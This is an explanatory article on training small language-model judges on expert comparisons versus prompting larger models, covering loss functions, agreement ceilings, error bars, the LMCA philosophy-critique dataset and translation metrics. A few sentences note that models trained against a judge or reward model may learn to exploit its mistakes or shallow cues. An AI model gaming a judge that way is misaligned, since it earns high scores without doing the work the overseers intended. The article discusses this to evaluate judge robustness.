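# Can small models trained on expert comparisons judge as well as much larger models?

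## What is being compared, and how it is measured

A judge model is a language model that scores, ranks or chooses between pieces of work, such as school essays, translations, arguments or research proposals. Developers use judge models to compare AI systems, to sort more text than people have time to read, and to provide scores for training other models. The simplest kind is a prompted model, a general-purpose system that receives instructions on how to judge, and perhaps a few examples, but no further training for the task. Developers who want better verdicts can switch to a larger model, which costs more to run, or train a small model on the verdicts of people with recognised skill in the field. Whether the small model then agrees with experts as often as the much larger one depends a good deal on which large model is used for comparison and how agreement is measured.

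No More Marking, an organisation that runs writing assessments for British schools, had 5,251 pupils in their first year of secondary school write a short piece about improving the environment. Teachers saw two pieces at a time and picked the better one, and a language model was prompted to do the same. *So, can AI assess writing?* reports that the model agreed with 81% of the teachers' 3,640 decisions. In the organisation's previous assessment of that year group, teachers had agreed with each other 87% of the time. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes a later, much larger round, in which teachers made 133,983 decisions and agreement between teachers and the AI was 83%.

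Those 133,983 decisions provide a check on the prompted model, but someone could also train a model a hundredth of its size on most of them and test whether it too reaches 83% on the rest.

### Comparing and scoring

A pairwise label records which of two essays a teacher thinks is better, while a pointwise label gives a single essay a mark, such as 14 out of 20. No More Marking first asked the AI for marks and found that it made baffling errors and often departed from the human consensus. The AI agreed closely with human judgements only when the organisation switched to asking it to compare pairs of essays.

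The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out the theory behind comparison in 1927. In his account, the impression an item makes varies around a fixed value from one occasion to the next, and the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. Two essays of nearly equal quality will therefore each win about half the time, while a much better essay will almost always win, so how often one essay beats the other shows how far apart they are in quality, without anyone giving a mark.

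Comparing can be easier than scoring partly because it needs no personal scale. A strict marker and a lenient one may give the same essay 11 and 15 and still agree on which of two essays is better. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tests the two methods on seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way. On distances between cities, people who compared directly were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for people who gave numbers. On areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%. Comparing was also faster. In a task about spelling mistakes, the median time was 144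 seconds for comparing and 525 seconds for counting.

These were crowd workers, mostly answering questions with a true numerical answer. The task most similar to judging prose was rating advertising taglines, where the advantage of direct comparisons almost vanished. People disagreed with each other on 29% of direct comparisons and on 31% of comparisons derived from scores. A comparison also provides less information than a score, since it gives a single bit rather than a number between 0 and 100. Shah and colleagues showed mathematically that the estimation error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as labels accumulate, so the better choice depends on how noisy each format is for the people and the task at hand. They recommend collecting a few labels of both kinds on items with known answers before deciding.

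### Four ways to train on a verdict

Every method below starts from an existing language model and a file of records, each holding two items and the expert's choice between them.

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct training method. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer writes a prompt that contains both essays and asks for the letter A or B, then looks up the probability the model gave to the expert's choice. The loss, the number that training is meant to lower, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the expert chose A and the model gave A a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. For each record in turn, the training procedure changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many developers use LoRA, a variant that takes fewer computing resources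 because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

The target can also include reasons. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge learns to write a rationale and then a verdict. If the small model's own rationale led to the correct verdict, it is used for training. Otherwise, a teacher model provides the rationale. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) similarly has the judge analyse both answers before giving a verdict, and treats that verdict as a classification at a designated place in the output.

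A scalar reward model gives up words altogether. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: the developer adds a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into one number, r. The model scores each item separately, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, converts the two scores into a probability:

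P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the expert preferred A, the loss is

loss = −ln P(A beats B)

Suppose essay A scores 1.2 and essay B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives A a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.69, of winning. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the expert prefers A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the expert prefers B. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave the expert's verdict, so a verdict for B would change them more than twice as much as a verdict for A.

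The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. The formula also places all items on a single scale. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C even more often. A scalar reward model therefore cannot reproduce the preferences of an expert panel that usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The reward model learns from pairs but can then score items one at a time. Developers can train another model to raise that score, though it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that a prompted judge's criteria are in the prompt, where anyone can edit them, whereas a reward model's criteria come from its training data. A reward model also usually gives no explanation for its score.

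Direct preference optimization, or DPO, applies the same formula to the judge's own writing. After an expert has compared two essays, the model writes several judgements of them, each with some reasoning and a verdict. The developer then forms a training pair from one judgement that reached the expert's verdict and one that did not. To score each judgement, DPO divides its probability under the model being trained by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant. The two scores replace rA and rB in the Bradley-Terry loss. Training makes the model favour judgements with correct verdicts over those with wrong ones more strongly than the starting model did. *JURIST* (2026) trains small judges of computer code in this way, with correct selections as the preferred text and both wrong and badly formatted selections as the rejected text.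 Its labels come from running the programs against tests, so no human has to supply them.

Reinforcement learning scores each judgement individually instead of pairing it with another. The model writes a judgement and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not, and training makes rewarded judgements more likely. In the common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several judgements of the same pair, and each judgement's reward is compared with the group's average. If six of eight are right, the average is 0.75, so the right ones score 0.25 above it and the wrong ones 0.75 below. If all eight verdicts agree, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that pair. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rewarding correct verdicts the dominant way to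 train judges and names two weaknesses. Every token in a judgement gets the same credit, whether or not it affected the verdict, and training makes no use of any reasons the labeller wrote down.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much the training method matters. The team at Meta used reinforcement learning to train judges on 22,000 pairs that an earlier recipe, EvalPlanner, had used with two rounds of DPO. On one public benchmark for judges, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 59.8% against EvalPlanner's 54.1%, and the 70-billion version scored 69.6% against 67.9%. The two recipes also use different prompts, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the gain.

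### Separating size from access to labels

Suppose that a trained model with 8 billion parameters agrees with experts as often as a prompted model with 70 billion. That is enough to decide which of the two to run, but it doesn't show that size is unimportant, because the smaller model was also trained on the experts' labels. The larger model may have failed to do better only because its prompt didn't describe what these particular experts care about.

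A fairer comparison gives the large model some of this information in its prompt, either as instructions written by experts or as labelled examples. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) tried four prompting techniques with six models on ten datasets. They found that examples in the prompt generally helped, while asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining several runs did not bring similar benefits. If a small trained model still judges as well as a large one that has good instructions and examples, the labels probably contain something that experts find hard to write down or that a handful of examples cannot convey.

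To isolate size, one has to train the large model on the same labels by the same method. The results of Whitehouse and colleagues allow all but the test with expert instructions, since they report both models before and after training:

| Model | Prompted | Trained on the same 22,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 55.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 65.8% | 69.6% |

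Training added about four points at either size, and the larger model was about ten points better with or without training, so the small trained judge scored below even the large model that was only prompted. This is weak evidence about expert labels because the training pairs were synthetic and no expert took part. For most pairs, a model produced the worse answer by answering a deliberately distorted version of the question. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so the ten-point gap is not purely an effect of size.

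With model size held fixed, access to labels can improve a judge by far more than four points, or not at all. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) gave every method the same 256 human labels. On LLMBar, a benchmark on which superficial cues mislead judges, agreement with the human labels was 0.437 for the model's own verdicts, 0.774 for a simple classifier that uses the model's internal states, and 0.881 after LoRA fine-tuning. On JudgeBench, where the length of an answer doesn't indicate whether it is better, neither technique helped. This suggests that a few hundred labels can quickly correct a systematic mistake but cannot supply an ability that the model lacks.

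Measured agreement also depends on who made the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. The scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowd workers. Making the judge 64 times larger did not close that gap. The crowd workers' ratings were consistent enough with each other that noise does not explain the result. The two groups were rating different things, and making a prompted model larger gives it no information about which group's ratings it will be compared with.

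A small model may judge nearly as well as a larger one even before it is trained to judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), a prompted model with 14 billion parameters agreed with the reference verdicts 89.55% of the time across eight benchmarks, and one with 4 billion agreed 87.81% of the time. Neither had been trained as a judge. When the starting gap is this small, a trained small model that matches a larger one is weak evidence that the labels helped, so a useful experiment reports the small model's accuracy both before and after training.

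The companies behind most of the leading commercial models do not disclose their models' sizes, so when a small open model beats a commercial one, "much larger" is usually an inference from price and general ability. Whitehouse and colleagues, for example, could list DeepSeek-R1 at 671 billion parameters but had no figure for OpenAI's o1-mini. Published counts can also mislead, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. *JudgeProfile* (2026), whose 21 judges range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, counts total parameters.

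### Pairwise accuracy and the share of the gap closed

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the item that the label prefers. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends on the pairs as well as the judge. In the schools' data, teachers and the AI disagreed most often when the two essays were close in quality. Half of the 22,913 disagreements in the larger round involved essays within 15 points of each other, on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700. If No More Marking had left out the close pairs, agreement would have gone up with no change in the judge. A judge with 83% accuracy on essays is therefore not necessarily better than one with 75% accuracy on translations.

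The order of the items can distort the figure too. *JudgeProfile* excludes its two smallest judges from the main analysis because they chose whichever item came second about 80% of the time, even after the researchers swapped the items. A stricter measure counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right item in both orders. On one set of pairs, Whitehouse and colleagues' untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 54.7% of the time in a single order and 30.2% of the time in both, compared with the 25% expected in both from guessing at random each time.

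High accuracy on held-out records from the same source does not prove that a judge has learned the experts' criterion. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned models of 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. On tasks absent from the training data, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 5.5% and the larger model's from 51.4%, both to nearly 100%. The researchers then altered the records without moving the erroneous step. The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning.

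Experiments with different starting scores can be compared by the share of the gap closed, which is the small model's gain from training divided by its original distance from the large model. Suppose training takes a small model from 62% to 74%, and a large prompted model scores 78%. The small model has gained 12 of the original 16 points, so it has closed 75% of the gap. If the large model reaches 84% after training on the same labels, the original gap is 22 points and the same gain closes only 55% of it. The share therefore means little unless one knows which large model was used for comparison. It is also unreliable when the original gap is small, because an error of a point or two in either score can then double the result or make it negative.

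### The agreement ceiling

No judge can expect to score 100% when the experts themselves disagree. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two experts each find it 80% of the time, independently. Both are right on 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. A judge that performed like a third such expert would also score 68% against either of them. A perfect judge would score 80%, because it would differ from an expert's label only where the expert was wrong. The ceiling in this example is therefore 80%, not the 68% rate at which the experts agree.

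Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the ceiling on a model's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this idea by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two noisy annotators labelled 1,000 training items between them, and a simple statistical model was trained on those labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's agreement with the annotators on new items was 0.67, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.58, because the model had averaged out their random errors. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the annotators relied on something the model could not observe, which is the risk in using a small model to judge subtle work.

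How often experts are right can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated from how often they agree. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) builds on this relation between agreement and accuracy. The teachers' 87% agreement would correspond to each teacher being right about 93% of the time, so even a perfect judge could expect to match a single teacher's decisions only about 93% of the time.

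That estimate is probably too high. First, some pairs are harder than others. If experts are always right on half the pairs and right 60% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is 80%. They would agree on 76% of pairs, from which the simple formula would infer an accuracy of 86%. Second, experts share biases. When No More Marking reviewed its largest disagreements, it found that poor handwriting had misled some teachers. Two teachers who both mark down the same untidy script will agree without being right.

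Noisy labels also shrink the measured differences between judges, so a small judge looks closer to a large one than it is. If the experts are right 80% of the time, a true advantage of 10 points is measured as 6. The share of the gap that training closes is unaffected, because the gain and the gap shrink by the same factor. Collecting more labels per pair also helps, since the majority verdict of three such experts is right about 90% of the time. Calderon and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a single correct label. It compares a model with at least three human annotators on 50 to 100 items and estimates how often the model's answer is at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator's, judged, for instance, by how close each is to the majority.

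### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so a different sample of pairs would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard calculation. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For an accuracy of 80% on 200 pairs, the standard error is 2.8 points and the interval extends about 5.5 points either way. Narrowing that to 2 points would take more than 1,500 pairs.

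The formula is valid only if the pairs are independent, and they are not when the same essay appears in twenty of them. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

Running both judges on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because they tend to find the same pairs hard. Suppose a large judge scores 82% and a small one 78% on the same 200 pairs. If the scores are treated as coming from separate experiments, the four-point difference has a margin of error of 7.8 points. If the two judges gave different verdicts on only 20 pairs, and the large one was right on 14 of them, the margin falls to 4.3 points. The interval runs from just below zero to a little over 8 points in the large judge's favour. A researcher could truthfully report no significant difference even though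 the small judge might be 8 points worse.

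## Critiques of philosophical and AI safety arguments

Philosophy is hard for models of any size to judge because nobody can look up the right answer. Philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but many on both sides would agree that a particular objection to it is serious. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) therefore have experts rate arguments instead of conclusions. They call a question conceptual when it has no accessible right answer and no accepted method of finding one, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. This includes most of philosophy and many questions about how to make advanced AI safe.

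### Positions, critiques and ratings

The group now calls its dataset LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each record has a position (a text that makes a claim or argues for one), a critique of that position, and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, on subjects including decision theory, philosophy and the risks of advanced AI. Many of the positions come from books, blogs and students' coursework. Language models wrote about half the critiques in the 2025 version.

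One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that everything she believes is true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because it is a fact about Aunt Dahlia that she holds the belief, whether or not she is right. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique opens with almost the same words, but its objection is to the premise that all her beliefs are true. Some of those beliefs are about what people ought to do, so anyone who accepts the premise has already accepted moral claims. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which was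 only prompted, gave the mistaken critique 0.9.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- Centrality is how much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique argues.
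- Dead weight is the share of the text that adds nothing to the argument.
- Single issue is whether the critique sticks to one point.
- The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, an estimate of how far the critique refutes the position. Raters then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

Raters often score a critique's centrality and strength differently but agree more closely on the product, so the product is more reliable than either score. One critique argues against approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. One rater gave the critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The product is about a third for each rater, and both gave an overall score of 0.35.

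Emery Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. Other researchers independently rated some of the same ones, for a total of 2,140 ratings. A judge trained on LMCA therefore learns mostly from Cooper's ratings, and the overlapping ratings are the main evidence on whether other experts would agree with them.

When two raters differ widely, they discuss the critique. Either may add a new rating if the other points out something they overlooked, such as another way to read the position, but the original rating stays on record. Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest AI judges. This may have caught errors, but it may also have moved the labels slightly towards the models' ratings.

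To measure agreement, four to six people rated all or a large part of the same 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing the results. They were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, never just because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. On one critique, raters with opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct came to agree closely on its strength, which supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Three large disagreements remained, including one about a critique that asks whether a person born without legs and a person whose legs were removed by their government are equally free. Overall ratings depended on how persuasive each rater found this comparison, with Cooper giving the critique 0.35 and three others giving it between 0.70 and 0.78.

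### The weighted pairwise ranking error

The experts' labels are scores, but comparing a judge's scores directly with them can reward a judge that hasn't read the critiques. In 2025 only a few leading models had a smaller mean squared error on LMCA than a rule that gives every critique the dataset's average overall score, a little over 0.3. Cooper and colleagues therefore also check whether a judge orders critiques of the same position correctly, using a measure they call the weighted pairwise ranking error.

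Take two critiques, i and j, of one position, and suppose the expert's overall scores are ri and rj, with ri the higher. The judge's loss on the pair is:

- 0 if the judge also rates i higher
- (ri − rj)/2 if the judge rates them equally
- ri − rj if the judge rates j higher

The error for a position is the average loss over all its pairs, and the final figure is the average of these errors over positions. Each pair's loss is weighted by how far apart the expert rated the two critiques, so a mistake about two nearly equal critiques adds very little. Such a mistake matters less, and the expert may have ordered the two wrongly.

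Here are invented scores for three critiques of one position:

| Critique | Expert | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Each judge gets one of the three pairs wrong, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 67%. Judge 1 reverses B and C, which the expert separated by 0.1, so its error is 0.1/3, or 0.033. Judge 2 reverses A and B, which the expert separated by 0.6, so its error is 0.6/3, or 0.2. A judge that reversed all three pairs would have an error of (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1)/3, or 0.467. Rating all three equally would give half that, 0.233, as would random guessing on average.

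The size of the error therefore depends on how widely the expert's scores are spread. In the 2025 test of 856 pairs from 255 positions, random ratings had an error of 0.173. Reversing every pair would have doubled that to the maximum of about 0.35. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had an error of 0.080, which is about 77% below the maximum, compared with 50% for guessing. These percentages are easier to compare with the pairwise accuracies reported in other fields than the raw errors are.

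### Scores of prompted models

In the 2025 ranking, a company's newer and more expensive models generally judged better than its other models. Parameter count predicted accuracy less well. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had an error of 0.142, while Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion, had an error of 0.163, barely better than guessing. The margins of error are around 0.02 either way, so the order of those two is uncertain, but there is no sign that the larger one was better. An open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters had an error of 0.131.

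Experts probably ranked the critiques much more accurately than GPT-5. On the 52 shared critiques, raters' initial scores had ranking errors of 0.007 to 0.024 when compared with the group's final average, while GPT-5's error was 0.068. The comparison favours the raters because their own opinions went into that average. The margin of error on GPT-5's figure is also as large as the figure itself.

LMCA's public leaderboard uses a different scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines the LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement among raters that a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85, because the human ratings contain noise. The correlation covers critiques of different positions, so no formula converts an LMCA score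 into a ranking error.

The LMCA score makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. A test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent makes up 20%, and 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory make up the rest. As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. It must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, because full marks on the other two tests would add only 40 points to the index. Cooper and colleagues describe the best LMCA scores as still well below 85. The decision theory questions, which have definite answers, leave much less room for improvement. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing, according to Epoch AI. Fable 5 beats Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but not on the index, so general ability does not fully predict skill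 at this kind of reasoning.

Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the best models will begin to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. A small judge that matches this year's leading model could therefore be well behind next year's.

### Training on a distribution over digits

In 2026 the LMCA team tested whether its ratings could improve a smaller model. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and compared it with Claude Opus 4.8, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed.

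Prompted judges usually write out their reasoning before giving a rating. The rating then varies from run to run, so the team had been averaging several runs for each critique. Training a model to reason well by imitation would also require experts to write out examples of good reasoning, which takes much more work than rating. The researchers avoided both problems by asking for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning. They could then take the model's next-token probabilities for the ten digits, rescale them to add up to 1, and average the digits, weighted by these probabilities. If the model gives 10% to 6, 60% to 7 and 30% to 8, the rating is 7.2. This rating is the same on every run, and since it can fall between digits, two critiques rarely tie.

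The small model did only slightly worse without reasoning. In a preliminary evaluation, the untrained Qwen model had a ranking error of 0.1082 when it answered with a single digit and 0.0997 when it gave three reasoned answers per critique. Reasoning helped Opus 4.8 more, reducing its error from 0.0651 to 0.0501. The Opus figure without reasoning is approximate because the researchers could not see the model's token probabilities. Instead, they turned off extended thinking, asked for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers.

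Training such a judge to match its average rating to the expert's leaves the spread of its ratings unconstrained, because very different distributions can have the same average. If the expert's rating corresponds to 4.5, a model can meet the target by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, as though the critique were either worthless or perfect. Training on one correct digit ignores how far the other digits are from it. When the answer is 7, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to 7, so the loss is the same whether the rest goes to 6 or to 0.

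The researchers instead trained the model towards a whole distribution, a bell curve (or Gaussian) centred on the expert's rating r. The target probability q for each digit d, and the loss for a model that gives that digit probability p, have the form

q(d) ∝ exp(−(d − r)² / 2σ²)

loss = −Σ q(d) ln p(d)

where σ sets the width of the curve. With a rating of 7 and a width of 1, chosen here for illustration, the target gives about 40% to 7, 24% each to 6 and 8, and 5% each to 5 and 9. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution has exactly this shape, so it can't get by with half its probability at either end. Near misses also cost much less than distant ones, which is appropriate when experts themselves would often hesitate between a 6 and a 7.

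The researchers trained the judges using LoRA with a rank of 16, so the change to each large grid of parameters is the product of two thin grids only 16 numbers wide. For a 5,000 by 5,000 grid, that means training 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. They divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a separate judge for each, going through the training set three times. One training set had 343 critiques. At the 5 to 15 minutes per rating that Cooper and colleagues report for short texts, an expert could rate that many in roughly 30 to 85 hours.

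These labels are pointwise, so the experiment does not test training on comparisons. Cooper gave each critique its own score, and the model was trained to predict that score. The researchers used pairs only to calculate the trained judge's ranking error. Cooper's scores may still be partly comparative, because raters normally see critiques of the same position one after another. Pointwise training can use all the data, including the 163 of 442 positions in the 2025 version that had only one critique and so would have provided no pairs.

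Other researchers have used the same kind of labels without ranking the critiques. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tests models on a subset of LMCA by averaging the absolute differences between their scores and the expert's, with half the weight on the overall score. A judge that orders every critique correctly can still do badly on this measure if its scores are all too high.

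### How much of the gap training closed

All five trained judges ranked held-out critiques with less error than the original model. Training closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8, and the trained judges often did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and less capable Anthropic model. Both Claude models had an advantage because they wrote out full reasoning three times for each critique, while the small judge produced a single digit. For someone with thousands of critiques to sort, a small judge may be worth using because it closes half the gap with a small fraction of the computation.

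Three epochs turned out to be too few. The researchers took one of the five splits and trained a new judge on it for twelve epochs, with these results on the held-out critiques:

| Training | Error in English | Error in Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

If guessing has an error of about 0.173 here, as it did in 2025, then by the English figures the judge avoided 68% of the possible loss before training, 78% after three epochs and 85% after twelve. The twelve-epoch run trained on 262 critiques instead of 343, because the researchers set aside a quarter of the training positions for validation. The model's fit to its training ratings scored 0.20 after three epochs and 0.98 after twelve. Its error on new critiques kept falling, although a fit that close often means that a model has memorised its examples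 and will do worse on new ones.

The small judge's final error of 0.0532 is not directly comparable with the 0.0501 that Opus 4.8 scored when it reasoned. The Opus figure comes from the preliminary evaluation, which used a different set of critiques, and ranking error depends heavily on which critiques are tested. A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. The first three epochs reduced the error on this split by 0.0348. If that was half the distance to Opus, as it was across the splits in general, Opus would have scored about 0.041 on the same critiques, and the twelve-epoch judge would have closed about 82% of the gap. Using 0.0501 instead gives 95%. This split may not have been typical, so neither percentage is a measurement, and the twelve-epoch result needs repeating on the other four splits.

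The judge improved on all five splits, so the result is unlikely to come from one lucky division of the data. But the splits draw on the same critiques, nearly all rated by Cooper, so they are weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be. The judge may also have partly learned Cooper's own rating habits.

Opus had little opportunity to learn those habits. The researchers adapted its prompt from a baseline in the 2025 paper. The prompt explains in a paragraph what overall scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean, and it contains no rated examples. Cooper and colleagues had found that examples can get models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes, so a longer prompt with rated critiques might have widened the gap. The researchers also didn't train a larger model on the same labels. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred expert ratings can greatly improve a 27-billion-parameter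 judge, but not how much better a larger model would be if both had the ratings.

### What the judge learned

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, especially those written by language models. On one test split, 100 critiques had an expert rating of 0.1 or less. The untrained model gave the 58 model-written ones an average score of 0.72 and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or higher. It gave the 42 human-written ones an average of 0.62 and rated 10% of them at 0.9 or higher. After training, the model rated none of the 100 that highly.

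The trained judge must have learned something that distinguishes better critiques from worse ones, because its ranking error is lower. A model that had only learned to lower every score equally would produce the same zeros, but the order of the critiques, and so the ranking error, would not change.

The trained judge could still have learned something shallow. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that a critique's authorship is related to its quality in this dataset. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves, in a distinct style, are almost always strong. They suspected that a judge could use such differences to do well on LMCA in meaningless ways. A judge that had learned to recognise model-written prose and mark it down would reduce its error without following the arguments.

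The way the researchers collected critiques may also have made the original model look weaker than it is. They had language models write many critiques, had their best AI judges rate them, and then chose mostly from those on which the judges disagreed, along with some that the judges rated highly. AI judges are therefore more likely to overrate the weak model-written critiques in LMCA than most other weak critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls this selection fairly weak, and the researchers did not target Qwen 3.6-27B in particular. Still, training might help less on critiques collected in another way.

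The researchers tested whether the judge depended on wording by having it rate rewritten versions of the critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, and both models rated the rewritten critiques almost exactly as they had rated the originals. The judge is therefore very unlikely to have memorised expressions that go with low ratings, and the untrained model's mistakes were not tied to particular phrases either.

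Results on the Mandarin translations were less consistent. After three epochs, two of the five trained judges did worse on them than the untrained model. The researchers tried longer training on one split, and it seems to have solved much of the problem there. The error in Mandarin fell to 0.0547, almost as low as in English. A judge that relied on the sound of English prose written by language models would have lost most of its advantage on the translations.

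Many shallow cues, such as length and the number of separate objections, would survive both rewriting and translation. Weak critiques may also make recognisable kinds of complaint, such as that a position ignores the complexity of an issue or fails to justify its assumptions. Marking down these complaints is often correct, since the LMCA rubric gives little credit for generic points. But a judge that relied on such cues would be easy to fool with a bad argument in an unfamiliar form, and the researchers expect this sort of exploitation to be a major challenge if anyone trains other models to get high scores from the judge.

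A more direct test would calculate the ranking error only on pairs of critiques with the same kind of author and similar length. The two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia begin almost identically, but the sound one is more than three times as long. A judge that favours longer critiques would therefore prefer it without working out which premise contains the moral claim.

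## Quality of translations and of writing in many languages

Machine translation has the longest record of small trained judges competing with large prompted ones, because the field has collected human judgments every year since 2008. WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, lists the labels available for building judges. Until 2015, annotators ranked several translations of the same text. From 2016 they scored each translation, and from 2020 the collection also records individual errors. Each year some teams enter translation systems in one contest and others enter judges in a second, and the organisers compare the judges' scores with human ratings.

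Translation researchers call these judges metrics. Many metrics compare a translation with a reference, usually a human translation of the same text. A reference-free metric uses only the original and the translation to be judged.

### How COMET and MetricX work

*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes the three parts of COMET, a model from the translation company Unbabel. An encoder, which is a language model that already handles many languages, turns each token of the original, the translation and the reference into a vector (a list of numbers). A pooling layer combines the vectors for each text into one. A small network then turns the three resulting vectors into a score, and training brings that score closer to the one a human gave.

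An early version learned from rankings instead. Each training record in *COMET* (2020) has an original s, a reference r, a better translation h⁺ and a worse one h⁻. The model places all four as points in a space, where d is the distance between two points, and training lowers what is known as a triplet loss:

loss = max(0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε) + max(0, d(r, h⁺) − d(r, h⁻) + ε)

Suppose the margin ε is 1, the better translation is 2.0 from the original and the worse one is 2.4. The first term is then 0.6. Training moves the better translation closer and the worse one further away until the distances differ by at least 1. The term is then zero, and the pair no longer affects training. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, never quite reaches zero. To score a new translation, this version of COMET takes the harmonic mean of its distances from the original and the reference. Distances of 2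 and 3 give a score of 2.4, and lower scores are better.

COMET-22, the version that researchers now use as a standard baseline, predicts scores. Its encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-large, has about 550 million parameters. COMET-22 was trained mainly on direct assessments, the single overall scores that annotators gave translations in the contests of 2017 to 2019 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

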